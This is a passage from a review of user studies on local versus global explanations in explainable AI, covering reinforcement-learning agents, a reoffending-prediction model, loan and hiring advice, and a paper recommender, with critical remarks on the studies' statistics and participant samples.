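The global explanation did better here, but the graph showed the route from start to finish, which would have helped people judge whether the agent would arrive. The 74% is also doubtful. It is given as an average over three agents with different safety mechanisms, but the paper's breakdown gives 80%, 40.2% and 73.3%, which average 64.5%. That is lower than the result for the local values.

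*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* compares two types of local explanation, so they do not differ in scope. In a laboratory, 124 people with no training in AI watched an agent make 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. Each person saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither, and then described how the agent worked. People who saw bars gave better descriptions than people who did not (p = 0.012), while the benefit of maps was less certain (p = 0.086). Only the group that saw both did significantly better than the group that saw neither. These figures do not establish that bars are better than maps, because they do not compare the two directly.

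The bars helped people find a fault in the agent, which expected large penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. All eight participants who noticed this had seen the bars. About half of all participants saw bars, so if the bars made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 256.

| Local explanation | Intrinsic? | Cites the agent's aims? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
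| Saliency maps, Huber and colleagues | No | No | No significant benefit |
| Altered screens, *GANterfactual-RL* | No | No | Doubled the score for identifying priorities |
| Reward and risk values, Shefin and colleagues | No | Yes | Worse than a global graph for unprotected agents, unclear for protected ones |
| Reward bars, Septon and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Clear benefit, on questions about rewards |

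None of these studies tested an intrinsic local explanation that leaves out the agent's aims, such as a single rule from Szita and Lőrincz's Pac-Man player. Researchers could also use that player to compare local and global explanations more cleanly, by showing one group the rule that applies at a given moment and another group the whole list of rules. Both explanations would then come from the same source and use the same vocabulary. To test the effect of citing a goal, they could show the same rule with and without a note about its purpose.

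### Bail, loans and job applications

Other experiments test single-prediction explanations meant to help people make decisions. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 online workers to judge the fairness of a model that predicts reoffending. The model used records from Broward County, Florida, as did Angelino and colleagues' rule lists.

Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation, two global and two local. One global kind described how much each feature counts in general, and the other described how often past defendants in each category had reoffended. One local kind described what change would have reversed the prediction, and the other described what had happened to similar defendants.

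The researchers studied two fairness problems. Half of the participants judged a model trained on racially biased data, and the other half judged one trained on data corrected to reduce the bias. Everyone also saw some cases where changing only the defendant's race would have reversed the prediction. Participants rated these cases as less fair than others. The gap was larger with local explanations, but the evidence that its size depended on the kind of explanation was weak (p = 0.07).

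The most effective explanation stated outright that the prediction would have been different if the defendant had been of another race. It lowered the ratings mainly among people who already thought using race was unfair. About a third of participants thought using race was fair or were neutral.

These results support the idea that local explanations expose unfair cases, but not that global ones expose unfair models. Participants rated the biased model as less fair than the corrected one, but the statistical results don't show that global explanations made the difference easier to notice. Global explanations did, however, make the predictions seem fairer to people who already trusted machine learning. A global explanation might therefore reassure an auditor who is using it to look for problems.

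Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed two experiments with 242 people in total. Participants decided whether to approve loans or accept job candidates, with advice from an AI system that also displayed its confidence level. Some received local explanations of how much each feature contributed, and others received "model-centric" explanations.

When the AI was right, local explanations multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.46 (p = 0.03). The odds are the number of correct decisions for every wrong one. Based on the paper's coefficients, this is a rise from about 49% to 59% correct when the AI's confidence was low. High AI confidence almost tripled the odds.

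But when the AI is right, making a correct decision is the same as agreeing with it. An explanation that only made people more compliant would produce the same improvement, so studies also need to examine cases where the AI was wrong. Cau and Spano examined cases where it was wrong and had low confidence. They divided people by their "need for cognition", meaning how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Among people who scored low, those given local explanations copied the AI's mistakes less often than those given model-centric ones. The reverse was true among people who scored high.

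This result rests on 133 decisions, or about 33 for each combination of explanation and thinking style if they were evenly spread, and its p-value is 0.041. The size of the effect is also unclear. In the text, the rate of copying falls from 28% to 11% for one group and rises from 17% to 24% for the other. The coefficients imply much higher rates for the job task, with a fall from 81% to 62% and a rise from 67% to 80%. Both sets of figures show changes in the same directions, but I would be wary of designing explanations around someone's thinking style on this evidence.

 

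The label "model-centric" is also misleading in the loan task, where those explanations came from Anchors, a method that finds a rule sufficient to explain a single prediction. Both groups in that task therefore received local explanations. The task supplied 472 of the 1,066 decisions used to calculate the odds ratio, so the ratio does not measure the difference between local and global explanations. Only the job task compared the two, and the paper does not give a separate estimate for it. The analysis also had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether either kind was better than none.

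### Liking an explanation and understanding the system

Many studies measure whether people find an explanation clear, useful or satisfying. In *Comparing User Perception of Explanations Developed with XAI Methods*, Aechtner, Cabrera and colleagues (2022) tested the idea that novices prefer local explanations. They asked 60 people, 60% of them novices in AI, to rate two local and two global explanations of a model that predicts admission to graduate school.

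The highest-rated method was a global one, the partial dependence plot, which shows how the average prediction changes with one feature, such as an applicant's grades. Aechtner and colleagues found that experts liked both this plot and the other global explanation, a summary of SHAP values, but novices liked the plot and not the summary. Whether an explanation is local or global therefore does not by itself predict what novices prefer. The survey did not test whether the explanations helped anyone understand the model better.

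In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants rated local causal models of an agent 4.63 on average for helping them understand it and 4.38 for containing enough information. A global causal graph averaged 4.50 and 3.75. These ratings are opinions, and people can feel that they understand an agent when they do not.

In studies that measured both, explanations that improved understanding often did not increase satisfaction. Reward bars improved people's answers in the experiments by Septon and colleagues, but people who saw them were no more satisfied than people who watched high-stakes clips. In *GANterfactual-RL*, the altered screens doubled the understanding score, but a one-sided test for an increase in satisfaction gave a p-value of 0.996, which implies that people who saw the altered screens were significantly less satisfied than those who did not. Their better understanding also did not help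 them choose the right agent for a given goal.

Radensky, Downey and colleagues, in *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, found a similar gap between confidence and performance. They ran two studies of a system that recommends research papers, each with 30 computer-science researchers. Local explanations listed the terms behind one recommendation, and the global explanation listed the terms that mattered most overall. In the first study, participants who saw both kinds of explanation felt better able to explain how the system should improve, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

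In the second study, participants had to spot irrelevant recommendations and predict which relevant paper the system would wrongly rank last. The kind of explanation made no significant difference to their accuracy. On one of the two topics, people with both kinds of explanation took longer, perhaps because they had more to read. Radensky and colleagues caution that researchers are used to judging papers without explanations, so the task may have been too easy to reveal a benefit.

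Researchers can separate preference from understanding by measuring them in different studies. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023), each participant in one study saw a single kind of local explanation and answered questions about the agents' priorities. Participants in another study saw several kinds and ranked them. People need to see several kinds to rank them, but what they learn from one may affect their answers when they use the next.

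### Who took part

Most participants in these experiments were online workers or students. The people in the loan task were not loan officers, and those who assessed the reoffending model were not judges. Radensky and colleagues came closest to testing real users, since their participants regularly read computer-science papers. None of the experiments tested people whom a system had refused a loan or a job, or regulators and auditors checking a system they were responsible for.

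Developers are also missing from these experiments, although researchers often recommend saliency maps and risk estimates for finding faults. Huber and colleagues had 19 participants who had taken a course in AI or done research on it. Those who saw saliency maps did better at choosing between agents than those who did not, but each group had only four or five people. Shefin and colleagues designed their method partly to help developers repair agents, but tested it with students and online volunteers.

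The agents in these experiments played games, drove on a simulated highway or steered around obstacles. None was a language-model agent that took dozens of steps to do a task such as booking a flight, and nobody had to find the step where a long run went wrong.
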